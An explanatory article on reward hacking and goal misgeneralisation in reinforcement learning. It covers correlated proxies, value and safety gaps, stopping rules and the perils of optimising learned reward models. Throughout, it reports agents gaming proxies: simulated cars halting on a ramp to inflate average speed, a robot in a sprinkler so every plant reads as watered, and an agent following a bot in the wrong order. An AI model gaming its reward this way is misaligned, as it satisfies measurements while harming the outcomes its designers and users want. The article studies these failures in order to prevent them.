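# How losing the correlation between a proxy and the true objective can make optimised policies harmful

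## What it means for a proxy to lose its correlation with the true objective

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Designers often cannot measure what they want during training, so they reward a measurable quantity that usually correlates with it, called the *proxy reward*. The *true reward*, or true objective, is the function that scores outcomes as the designers want them scored. A proxy that tracks the true reward well in familiar situations may track it badly, or not at all, in the situations a trained agent ends up in.

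In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained software to control simulated cars joining a motorway from a ramp, while a standard model of human driving controlled the other cars. The aim was short commutes and smooth driving, but the proxy used average speed in place of commute time. In ordinary driving, faster traffic means shorter commutes. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. The cars on the main road, which were far more numerous, then didn't have to slow down for merging traffic, so average speed rose even though the cars on the ramp were stationary.

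As an invented example, suppose 18 cars are on the main road and 2 are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second, so that is the average speed. If the ramp cars stand still, the other 18 can travel at 25, which raises the average to 22.5. The second arrangement scores higher on the proxy, even though the two ramp cars never complete their commutes.

### Policies, returns and where a policy goes

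A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which an agent chooses actions: for each state $s$ it gives a probability to each action $a$. At the junction the software observes the position and speed of the controlled car and its neighbours, and the action is an acceleration. The *return* of a policy is the reward it collects over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi,R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\bigr]$$

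Here $R$ is a reward function, $s_0$ and $a_0$ are the state and action at the first time step, $s_1$ and $a_1$ those at the next, and $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how fast later rewards fade. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ turns the sum into a weighted average. The *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of this weighted time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. With it the return becomes

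$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The proxy and the true reward in this identity are fixed functions of state and action, so training changes only the weights $\mu_\pi$. At the junction, the state-action pair "stationary on the ramp, no acceleration" always had a high proxy reward and a low true reward, but it did no damage as long as drivers spent almost no time in it.

Judging a proxy therefore requires some ordinary behaviour to judge it against, called the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For the junction, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a policy that imitates the human-driving model.

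### The correlation and its distribution

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers, when they write a reward by hand, usually have some range of behaviour in mind and choose a proxy that captures their aim within it. Their definition makes this exact. Write $\tilde R$ for the proxy and $R$ for the true reward. Then $\tilde R$ is an *r-correlated proxy* with respect to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if $r>0$ and

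$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\right)\left(\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_{R}}\right)\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}$ is an average over state-action pairs, weighted by how much time the reference policy spends in each. The first bracket measures how far a pair's proxy reward lies above or below its average under the reference policy, in units of its standard deviation $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. The second bracket does the same for the true reward. When the two rewards tend to be high together and low together, the products of the brackets are mostly positive and $r$ approaches 1. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which is undefined if either reward is constant over the distribution, because the formula then divides by zero.

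Rewards learned from data can also meet the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the correlation $r$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the learned reward's mean squared error, over the reference policy's state-action pairs, is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance. For example, an error of a tenth of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9, but only over the behaviour that supplied the data.

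A proxy loses its correlation with the true objective when the same formula gives a lower value over a different distribution. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so those state-action pairs carry almost no weight in $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and barely affect $r$. Once a policy stops there indefinitely, they dominate the calculation. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated the idea in 1975, writing about monetary policy: an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Marilyn Strathern, who got the idea through Keith Hoskin, popularised it. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025), it long had no mathematical form.

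The distribution depends on what counts as a single observation as well as on the policy. Suppose there are two drives of two steps each. The pairs of proxy and true reward are (0, 1) and then (4, 5) in the first drive, and (1, 0) and then (5, 4) in the second. Within each drive, the step with the higher proxy reward also has the higher true reward, and the correlation over all four steps is 0.88. But the totals for the two drives are (4, 6) and (6, 4), so the drive with the higher proxy total has the lower true total, and the correlation over whole drives is −1.

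Published correlations for the junction differ in sign, perhaps partly because they were calculated differently. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation over state-action pairs under human-like driving, while Pan and colleagues found a negative one over 30 complete runs of policies taken from training. The policies also differed, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, offer a cleaner comparison. Their task is a maze in which a moving point must get round a wall to a goal. They compared several rewards with the true one, using runs from a random policy, runs from an expert policy, and a mixture of both. They designed one reward, Mirage, to mislead: it equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. They learned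 another reward from comparisons between pairs of runs. They report a distance $D$ rather than a correlation, but the correlation is $r=1-2D^2$.

| Proxy | Runs come from | r over single transitions | r over whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | random policy | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Mirage | expert policy | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Mirage | mixture | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Learned from comparisons | random policy | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
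| Learned from comparisons | expert policy | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Learned from comparisons | mixture | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

(The single-transition figures come after a correction that strips out added terms which cannot change which policy is best.)

Mirage looks flawless on expert behaviour because the expert never goes near the misleading spot. Yet policies trained on Mirage earned an average true return of −30.4, against −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward. The fault shows up on the mixture, which often gets round the wall and then strays from the goal, but even there the correlation over whole runs is high, at 0.94. The learned reward, by contrast, is better than its correlation suggests. That correlation is only 0.74 over whole expert runs, but policies trained on the learned reward earned −5.57, almost as much as those trained on the true reward. The correlation is probably low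 because expert runs are so alike that small errors in the learned reward are large relative to the variation between runs.

Another option is to treat each finished policy or model as one observation, with one proxy score and one true score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) does this and studies the correlation among only the models whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold. That correlation can be far lower than the correlation across all candidates, even though no score has changed. A reported correlation of 0.9 is therefore incomplete without the behaviour it was measured on, the unit of observation and any selection applied.

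### Levels and scale

Even a fully specified correlation omits important information. In the invented example below, each of four situations has the same proxy reward in environment A as in environment B.

| Situation | Proxy reward | True reward in A | True reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | −80 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | −90 |
| 4 | 4 | 13 | −70 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 11.5 | −85 |
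| Correlation with proxy | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The true rewards in B are ten times those in A, minus 200. The correlation is the same because the formula subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Gleave and colleagues state the general rule that adding a constant to either quantity, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the Pearson correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) therefore includes the mean and standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy as two separate constants, which $r$ does not determine.

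A correlation that persists after deployment does not prove that things are going well, because everything may have become worse by the same amount. Losing the correlation does not prove harm either. If a policy finds the best state and stays there, true reward does not vary, so $r$ is undefined even though the designers have the outcome they wanted. Working out how much harm a fall in correlation does requires measuring the harm itself.

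### Reward hacking, the value gap and the safety gap

Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy a second time, as a threshold. *Reward hacking* occurs, on their definition, when a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R).$$

The definition needs both conditions. If $r$ did not have to be positive, rewarding the exact opposite of the true objective would count as reward hacking, even though such a reward was never a reasonable proxy. Without the threshold, any imperfect policy might count. If a policy does worse than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the designers would have done better to leave the ordinary behaviour in place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same threshold.

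The threshold depends on the choice of reference policy. In one test environment, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the reference policy on the true reward and then added a 10% chance of a random action. A higher chance would have lowered the threshold, and some policies that fell short of it would have passed.

For that reason it helps to have a measure that does not depend on the reference policy. The *value gap* is the true return of the best possible policy minus that of the policy optimised for the proxy, in the same environment:

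$$\text{value gap}=\max_{\pi}J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{proxy}},R).$$

The technical literature calls this quantity regret. If we treat the policies trained on the true reward as the best available, Mirage has a value gap of about 25 in the maze. Whether that is large depends on the task, and *STARC* (2023) argues that the informative figure is the loss relative to the total reward available. A gap of 5 is trivial if the best and worst policies differ in value by 1,000, but close to total failure if they differ by 6.

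The value gap equals the amount by which the reference policy falls short of the best policy, plus the amount by which the proxy-optimised policy falls short of the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when the second amount is positive. A proxy-optimised policy can therefore fall far short of the best policy without reward hacking, as long as it improves on the reference policy.

Unlike the previous two measures, the *safety gap* separates dangerous outcomes from disappointing ones. It is the rate or cost of a harmful outcome under the proxy-optimised policy, minus the same figure under the reference policy. Evaluators have to specify the harm beforehand, for instance as crashes per million trips or hours of dangerously low blood sugar.

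A simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes shows that the two gaps can diverge. In the version Pan and colleagues studied, software decides how much insulin to give. The proxy is a medical measure of risk, and the true reward is based on the patient's expected cost, including hospital visits. They had in mind a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones did, but used more insulin. At the assumed prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. True reward therefore fell even though medical harm also fell. Pan and colleagues compared larger networks with smaller ones instead of with a reference policy, so the result is not strictly a safety gap, but it clearly shows that medical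 harm decreased.

Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles in the same simulator, making health the true reward and using a proxy that emphasised the price of insulin. Optimising that proxy drove typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range, so the loss of true reward was also a loss of safety. Whether the two losses coincide depends on what the proxy leaves out, which can't be determined from a correlation coefficient.

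A policy can also become much more dangerous while its expected return barely changes. Suppose a driving policy earns about 100 points a trip, a serious crash deducts 10,000 points, and optimisation raises the chance of a crash from 1 in a million trips to 11 in a million. The crash rate rises elevenfold, but the expected return falls by only a tenth of a point per trip, or 0.1%, which few evaluations would detect.

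### Two stricter definitions

Before the correlation definition, researchers tried to describe good proxies in stronger terms. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Formally, the proxy and the true reward must not rank any two policies in the set under consideration in opposite orders.

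Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy score than another but a lower true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, even though the other two rooms have a true value of 2 and the attic has a true value of 1.

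The first of those proxies is unhackable only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. Once policies may choose actions with any probability, almost no proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, two reward functions form an unhackable pair only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. As shown earlier, return is a sum of rewards weighted by visits, so a small change of policy changes the return by the sum of the changes in visits times the rewards. If neither condition holds, some small change in visits raises one return and lowers the other, and because every nearby policy is available, some policy makes that change. The same is true within the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, since that set also contains small changes in every direction. Their proof that other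 unhackable pairs always exist covers only finite sets of policies.

The result rules out a guarantee of this kind for practically any imperfect proxy, but it does not show that practically every imperfect proxy leads to harm. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy is hackable if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never come across either. The definition also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. Average speed at the junction is hackable in this sense, but so is a proxy that would have caused no trouble there.

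Another approach, from work on decision-making under uncertain models, requires the proxy to stay within a fixed distance of the true reward: $|\tilde R(s,a)-R(s,a)|\le c$ for every state and action. No policy's return can then differ by more than $c$ between the two rewards. The best policy for the true reward therefore loses at most $c$ when scored by the proxy, and the proxy-optimised policy scores at least as well under the proxy. Scoring the proxy-optimised policy by the true reward instead lowers its return by at most another $c$, so its true return is at most $2c$ below the best possible.

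A useful $c$ is hard to find. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that in many realistic cases the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. In the tomato-watering grid, a robot standing in the sprinkler perceives every plant as watered, so it gets a high proxy reward but no true reward. At the junction, the commute of a car stuck on the ramp grows without limit while average speed stays high. Any $c$ large enough to cover such states makes $2c$ too large to be a useful bound, and a smaller $c$ rules out average speed as a proxy, even though average speed describes ordinary traffic well.

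The correlation definition admits these proxies because it weights each state by how often the reference policy visits it. It therefore places no constraint on states that policy never visits. Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward in such states can be arbitrarily bad without changing $r$, the mean or the standard deviation. Bounds that use $r$ must therefore also limit how far the optimised policy departs from the reference policy, and parking a car on the ramp for an hour is already a large departure.

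## Two causes of the loss: a changed environment and the policy's own behaviour

How much time an agent spends in each state depends on its policy and its environment, so a change in either can lower the correlation. In an *imposed shift*, the environment changes between training and deployment for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a new layout, new weather or different road users. The policy and both reward functions stay the same. In a *policy-induced shift*, optimisation changes the policy until the agent visits different states, while the environment and both reward functions stay the same. The cars that stopped on the ramp are an example, since the road and the human drivers were the same throughout.

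*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes a similar distinction for machine learning in general. If a crash predictor is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, the shift is imposed, because the snow would have fallen anyway. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions changes its own data, because drivers who heed the warnings crash less often, and this shift is desirable. Reinforcement learning is designed to move the agent towards states with high reward, which does harm only if high proxy reward no longer goes with high true reward in those states.

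A shift caused by the policy's own behaviour begins during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that each update to the policy changes the distribution of its training data. Training can therefore reinforce whatever earns proxy reward in the new states. A shift caused by a changed environment usually comes after the last update, so training neither rewarded nor punished the behaviour that follows.

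### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

The reward at the junction was faulty because it was high for behaviour the designers did not want. A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that was correct at every training step. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studies this failure, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

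In one example, an agent in a three-dimensional world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, another bot that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and its reward fell well below zero, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck, which reduced its reward much less than competently pursuing the wrong goal did.

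The proxy in this example, following the other bot, is a goal that the designers never wrote down. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formally defines such shifts. A *level* is one instance of the environment, and a *distinguishing level* is one where a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can do badly on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels. Suppose a policy that pursues the proxy goal loses one point on each distinguishing level. If $\alpha$ is 0.001 and $\beta$ is 1, its average loss is 0.001 points in training, which creates almost no pressure to change the policy, and one point after deployment.

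Reward hacking usually involves policy-induced shift, and goal misgeneralisation usually involves imposed shift, but Shah and colleagues found a case of goal misgeneralisation in which the agent caused the shift itself. They put an agent in a small grid where it earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. The agent learned continuously, with no separate deployment. At first it was so unskilled that chopping faster always earned more reward. As it improved, it felled every tree in most copies of the grid, and it then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent permanently wiped out the trees. The agent's own improvement had caused the shift, and the reward was correct, since sustainable chopping earns the most reward over time.

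### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can find out which shift is responsible by running the trained policy in its training environment and scoring it by the true reward. If it does badly there, its own behaviour is enough to explain the loss. The change of environment is responsible if the policy does badly only in the new environment.

A test run has to last as long as deployment will, because a shorter one can miss failures that appear later. In another grid, Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step episodes to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes.

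The next step is to check how much *training* reward the policy collects where it fails. If it collects a lot, the reward is at fault, and if it collects little, the policy has learned the wrong goal or lost its competence. The last row below is an invented case in which designers reward a robot for leaving no visible dirt and train it in houses without rugs.

| Case | Fails in the training environment too? | Training reward where it fails | Fault |
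|---|---|---|---|
| Cars stop on the ramp | Yes | High | Reward |
| Agent fells every tree | Yes | Low | Learned goal |
| Agent follows the wrong bot | No | Low | Learned goal |
| Robot sweeps dirt under rugs | No | High | Reward |

The two causes need different remedies. Training on 100-step episodes stopped the needless shield collecting, because the agent then encountered situations without monsters. Training on more varied traffic would not fix the behaviour at the junction as long as stopping on the ramp still raised average speed.

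Checking the training reward is easy when the reward is a program, because a program can score any situation. It is harder when people supplied the feedback. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried that goal over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward would be at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a faulty reward and a wrongly generalised goal can also occur together.

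The terms "reward hacking" and "goal misgeneralisation" are also used loosely. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model that learned to choose answers by position because the correct answers to its training questions were at position A. The title uses the term "reward hacking", but the reward was correct on the training questions, and the text classes the result as goal misgeneralisation.

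The two kinds of shift merge when a deployed system changes its own users. Krueger and colleagues describe how a news recommender can change both who its users are and what they like. Inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, and exposure to a false story makes people more inclined to believe it later. The recommender may then become more accurate because the users it ends up with are easier to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of such feedback, writes $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Each candidate model therefore has its own test distribution, which records of past users cannot provide, so designers have to test the system on real or simulated users who can react to it.

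### Why optimisation first helps and then hurts

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically how a shift caused by the policy itself can turn gains into losses in environments with finitely many states and actions.

A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, so it marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. The points that some policy can reach are those that satisfy, for every state $s'$,

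$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a),\qquad \mu(s,a)\ge 0.$$

Here $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving there after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The equation balances the time spent in a state against the ways of getting there. All the conditions are linear, so the reachable points form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. An imposed shift changes the polytope's shape by altering $p_0$ or $P$, whereas optimisation moves the point within a fixed polytope.

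Return is the sum of occupancy times reward, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, the one in which its return rises fastest. Only the part of the reward that lies along the polytope affects how policies compare, because the rest adds the same amount to every policy's return. The angle $\theta$ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how far the two diverge, and it is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, a step straight along the proxy's direction also raises true return.

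Suppose a tutoring program repeatedly assigns one of three exercises. The proxy is the gain in exam marks and the true reward is the gain in understanding.

| Exercise | Marks (proxy) | Understanding (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Past papers | 5 | 3 |
| Explanations | 4 | 9 |
| Free browsing | 0 | 0 |

There is only one state, so a policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, and the polytope is a triangle. The program starts by choosing each exercise a third of the time, which gives an average of 3 for marks and 4 for understanding. Subtracting the average from each proxy reward gives (2, 1, −3), the direction in which marks rise fastest. The same subtraction for understanding gives (−1, 5, −4), and the angle between the two directions is about 52 degrees.

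Moving along the proxy's direction makes past papers and explanations more frequent and browsing less frequent. Understanding improves until browsing reaches zero, when the probabilities are 5/9 for past papers, 4/9 for explanations and 0 for browsing. At that point marks average 4.56 and understanding 5.67. The policy is now on an edge of the triangle, where the only way to raise marks further is to replace explanations with past papers. By the end the program assigns only past papers, and marks have risen to 5 while understanding has dropped to 3, below where it started.

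A larger environment has many more faces, and the path turns each time it reaches one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the policy always moves in the direction of steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment of the path to the next. The path therefore becomes less and less aligned with the proxy, and the risk of a fall in true return grows as optimisation continues. They expect practical training algorithms to follow such a path only approximately.

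### How often it happened

To see how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues generated four kinds of small environment: square grids, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, branching trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each one they drew two reward functions at random and set a random share of their values to zero. One was the true reward, and they blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies at different distances from it. They then optimised each proxy at increasing strengths, controlling the strength in two ways.

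True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. These cases include any drop from the peak, and most of the drops were small. They also include policies that still ended above their starting point, so 19.3% is not a rate of reward hacking. Because the rewards were drawn at random, the figure is also weak evidence of how often carefully chosen proxies will fail.

The drops were larger for proxies further from the true reward, as expected from the geometry, and smaller for agents that gave little weight to future rewards. The number of states made no clear difference, so the effect doesn't appear to be limited to tiny environments.

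### When to stop

A designer who knows only the proxy can't see when true return begins to fall. Karwowski and colleagues show that an upper bound on the angle $\theta$ is enough to stop in time. Suppose the next step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction. The true reward may lie up to $\theta$ further away, on the far side of the proxy, so its angle with the step may be as large as $\varphi+\theta$. If that exceeds 90 degrees, the step lowers return for at least one reward function that could be the true one. This happens exactly when $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$, which gives the rule: stop before the first step for which

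$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\lVert\mu_{i+1}-\mu_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert\tilde R_{\parallel}\rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance, and $\tilde R_{\parallel}$ is the part of the proxy along the polytope. In the tutoring example, the right side is 2.94. The gain per unit of distance is 3.74 on the way to the edge and 0.71 along it, so the rule stops the program at the edge, where understanding peaks on this path.

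A step that the rule allows never lowers true return, whichever reward within the assumed angle of the proxy is the true one. The final policy is therefore no worse than the starting policy, which rules out reward hacking if training starts from the reference policy. The final policy also has the highest worst-case true return of any policy on the path, provided that the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps falling. These guarantees no longer hold if the true angle is larger than the assumed bound.

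The rule does not lead to the best policy. In the example, assigning only explanations would give an understanding of 9, but no point on the path comes near that. The rule can also stop too early. If understanding were 9 for past papers and 5 for explanations, the program would still stop at the edge, with an average of 7.2, although continuing would have raised it to 9. In the experiments, stopping early removed every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. Losses were lowest in environments with random transitions and highest in grids with cliffs.

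The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a more basic objection to the angle itself in a comment on a blog post about the work, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. He argued that real failures come from proxies that stop being even roughly right outside familiar conditions, such as a British bounty on dead snakes that led people to farm snakes. A co-author replied that the angle weights all state-action pairs equally, whereas proxies often seem good only on the behaviour of a particular policy.

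In the tutoring example, when the reference policy chooses all three exercises equally often, the correlation $r$ is 0.62, the cosine of 52 degrees. If the reference policy instead assigns past papers only 2% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the correlation rises to 0.97. But the angle is still 52 degrees, and optimising marks still leads to assigning only past papers. A high correlation under the reference policy therefore doesn't give the bound on the angle that the stopping rule needs.

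### When an accurate reward model still gives a bad policy

The same gap between ordinary and optimised behaviour affects rewards learned from data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, describe an *error-regret mismatch*, in which a learned reward has low error on its data but the policy that is optimal for it has large regret. They measure error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards over a data distribution $D$, as a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's range. They scale regret from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

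Regret on this scale, like the value gap, does not show whether a policy does harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets the threshold for harm at the value the designers would get by deploying no agent. That value can lie anywhere between the two ends of Fluri and colleagues' scale.

The positive result is that a small enough error does bound regret, as long as the data cover every state-action pair. An average error of $\varepsilon$ still allows an error of up to $\varepsilon/D(s,a)$ times the reward range at a single pair, so the rarest pair sets the limit. If the learned reward is never off by more than $c$, the optimised policy loses at most $2c$, as shown earlier, and this already gives a bound on regret. Fluri and colleagues prove a slightly sharper one. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri states that regret stays below a chosen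 level $L$ whenever

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of }J}{\text{range of }R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

written here with returns as weighted averages, and that the condition is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible. If the data cover a million pairs equally and $L$ is 0.1, the average error must be below a ten-millionth of the reward range, even in the most favourable case where the two ranges are equal. Few reward models could meet that standard.

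The answer is much less comforting if we fix the error first and then ask which data are safe. Suppose a policy has a regret of at least $L$, and everything it does makes up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. Suppose also that a learned reward gives the highest possible reward to everything this policy does and equals the true reward everywhere else. Its average error is below $\varepsilon$, because it is wrong on less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, and by at most the full range. The bad policy is still optimal for this learned reward, since it collects the highest possible reward at every step.

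Better data may not help. Suppose there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies, no two of which share a state-action pair. Their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one policy has a share of $\varepsilon$ or less. Large regret is then possible under every data distribution. With an error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri's example is a chatbot that can give a harmful answer in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of those styles will hardly appear in the training data, so a reward model could rate one of them highly with almost no loss of measured accuracy.

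Designers often use *regularisation*, which subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy. If the data cover every state-action pair and the reference policy can be improved on even after the penalty, a small enough error guarantees that the optimised policy does better than the reference policy, and so rules out reward hacking.

A regularisation penalty of fixed strength does not remove the mismatch. A learned reward can still overrate bad behaviour by enough to outweigh the penalty, and its average error stays low if that behaviour is rare enough in the data. With the penalty, the behaviour has to be rarer for this to happen.

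Fluri and colleagues extend this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of fine-tuning language models. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimise the language model against it. They add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The reference model typically also generates the answers that people compare. If it gives a low enough probability to at least one bad answer for every prompt, a reward model can predict people's choices in these comparisons accurately and still lead to a policy with large regret. Language models spread tiny probabilities over vast numbers of possible answers, so Fluri and colleagues expect real systems to meet this condition.

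All these negative results concern the worst case. A data distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model with low error leads to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use, and does not settle how much of the failure seen in practice they explain.

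## How much true reward can be lost at each level of correlation

If a signal becomes less reliable while the policy that relies on it stays the same, true reward falls in proportion to the drop in correlation. Suppose a machine sorts glass bottles into clear and coloured bins, always following a light sensor. Half the bottles are clear, and the sensor reads "clear" half the time. Each correctly sorted bottle earns 1 point, and each mistake loses $c$ points because a stray bottle spoils the batch it lands in. As dust collects on the sensor, its readings match the bottles less often.

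Write the reading and the true colour as +1 or −1. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation $r$ is the average of their product. That average equals the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree, so they agree with probability $(1+r)/2$. The machine's average value per bottle is

$$V(r)=\frac{1+r}{2}-c\,\frac{1-r}{2}.$$

The average reward per bottle is linear in $r$. With $c=10$, every fall of 0.1 in the correlation lowers it by 0.55 points. At $r=0.9$ the machine sorts 95% of the bottles correctly and earns 0.45 points per bottle. At $r=0$ it sorts half of them correctly, no better than chance, and loses 4.5 points per bottle.

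The machine does harm, compared with leaving the bottles unsorted, when $c$ exceeds $(1+r)/(1-r)$. This threshold is 199 at $r=0.99$, 19 at $r=0.9$, 3 at $r=0.5$ and 1 at $r=0$. A small fall from a very high correlation therefore greatly lowers the loss per mistake at which the machine becomes harmful. But even at $r=0$ the machine does no harm if a mistake loses less reward than a success gains.

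Tasks that allow no mistakes lose value fastest when the correlation first starts to fall. If errors are independent, the chance of sorting ten bottles in a row correctly is 60% at $r=0.9$, 6% at $r=0.5$ and 0.1% at $r=0$. The chance drops by 40 percentage points between $r=1$ and $r=0.9$, but by less than 0.2 points between $r=0.1$ and $r=0$.

The link between correlation and agreement holds only if coloured and uncoloured bottles are equally common. Suppose 1% of the bottles are coloured and the sensor reads "coloured" at random 1% of the time. Its readings are correct for 98% of bottles, but their correlation with the true colour is 0.

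### The range of possible true gains

An optimised policy also changes how often each situation occurs, so its true reward depends on more than $r$. Suppose a packing plant has fourteen routines for filling boxes, and the reference policy uses them equally often. The proxy is the number of boxes packed per hour, and the true reward is the value of the goods that arrive intact. Measured in standard deviations from its average, the proxy is 2 for the fastest routine, 1 for each of four others, 0 for three and −1 for the remaining six. A policy optimised for the proxy uses only the fastest routine.

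Two numbers describe this change of behaviour. The *standardised proxy gain* $a$ is the rise in average proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, and here it is 2. The *chi-squared divergence* measures how far the occupancy measure has moved. It compares the time the two policies spend on each state-action pair through the ratio $L(s,a)=\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[(L-1)^2\bigr].$$

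In the plant, $L$ is 14 for the fastest routine and 0 for the other thirteen, so $\chi^2=(13^2+13\times 1^2)/14=13$.

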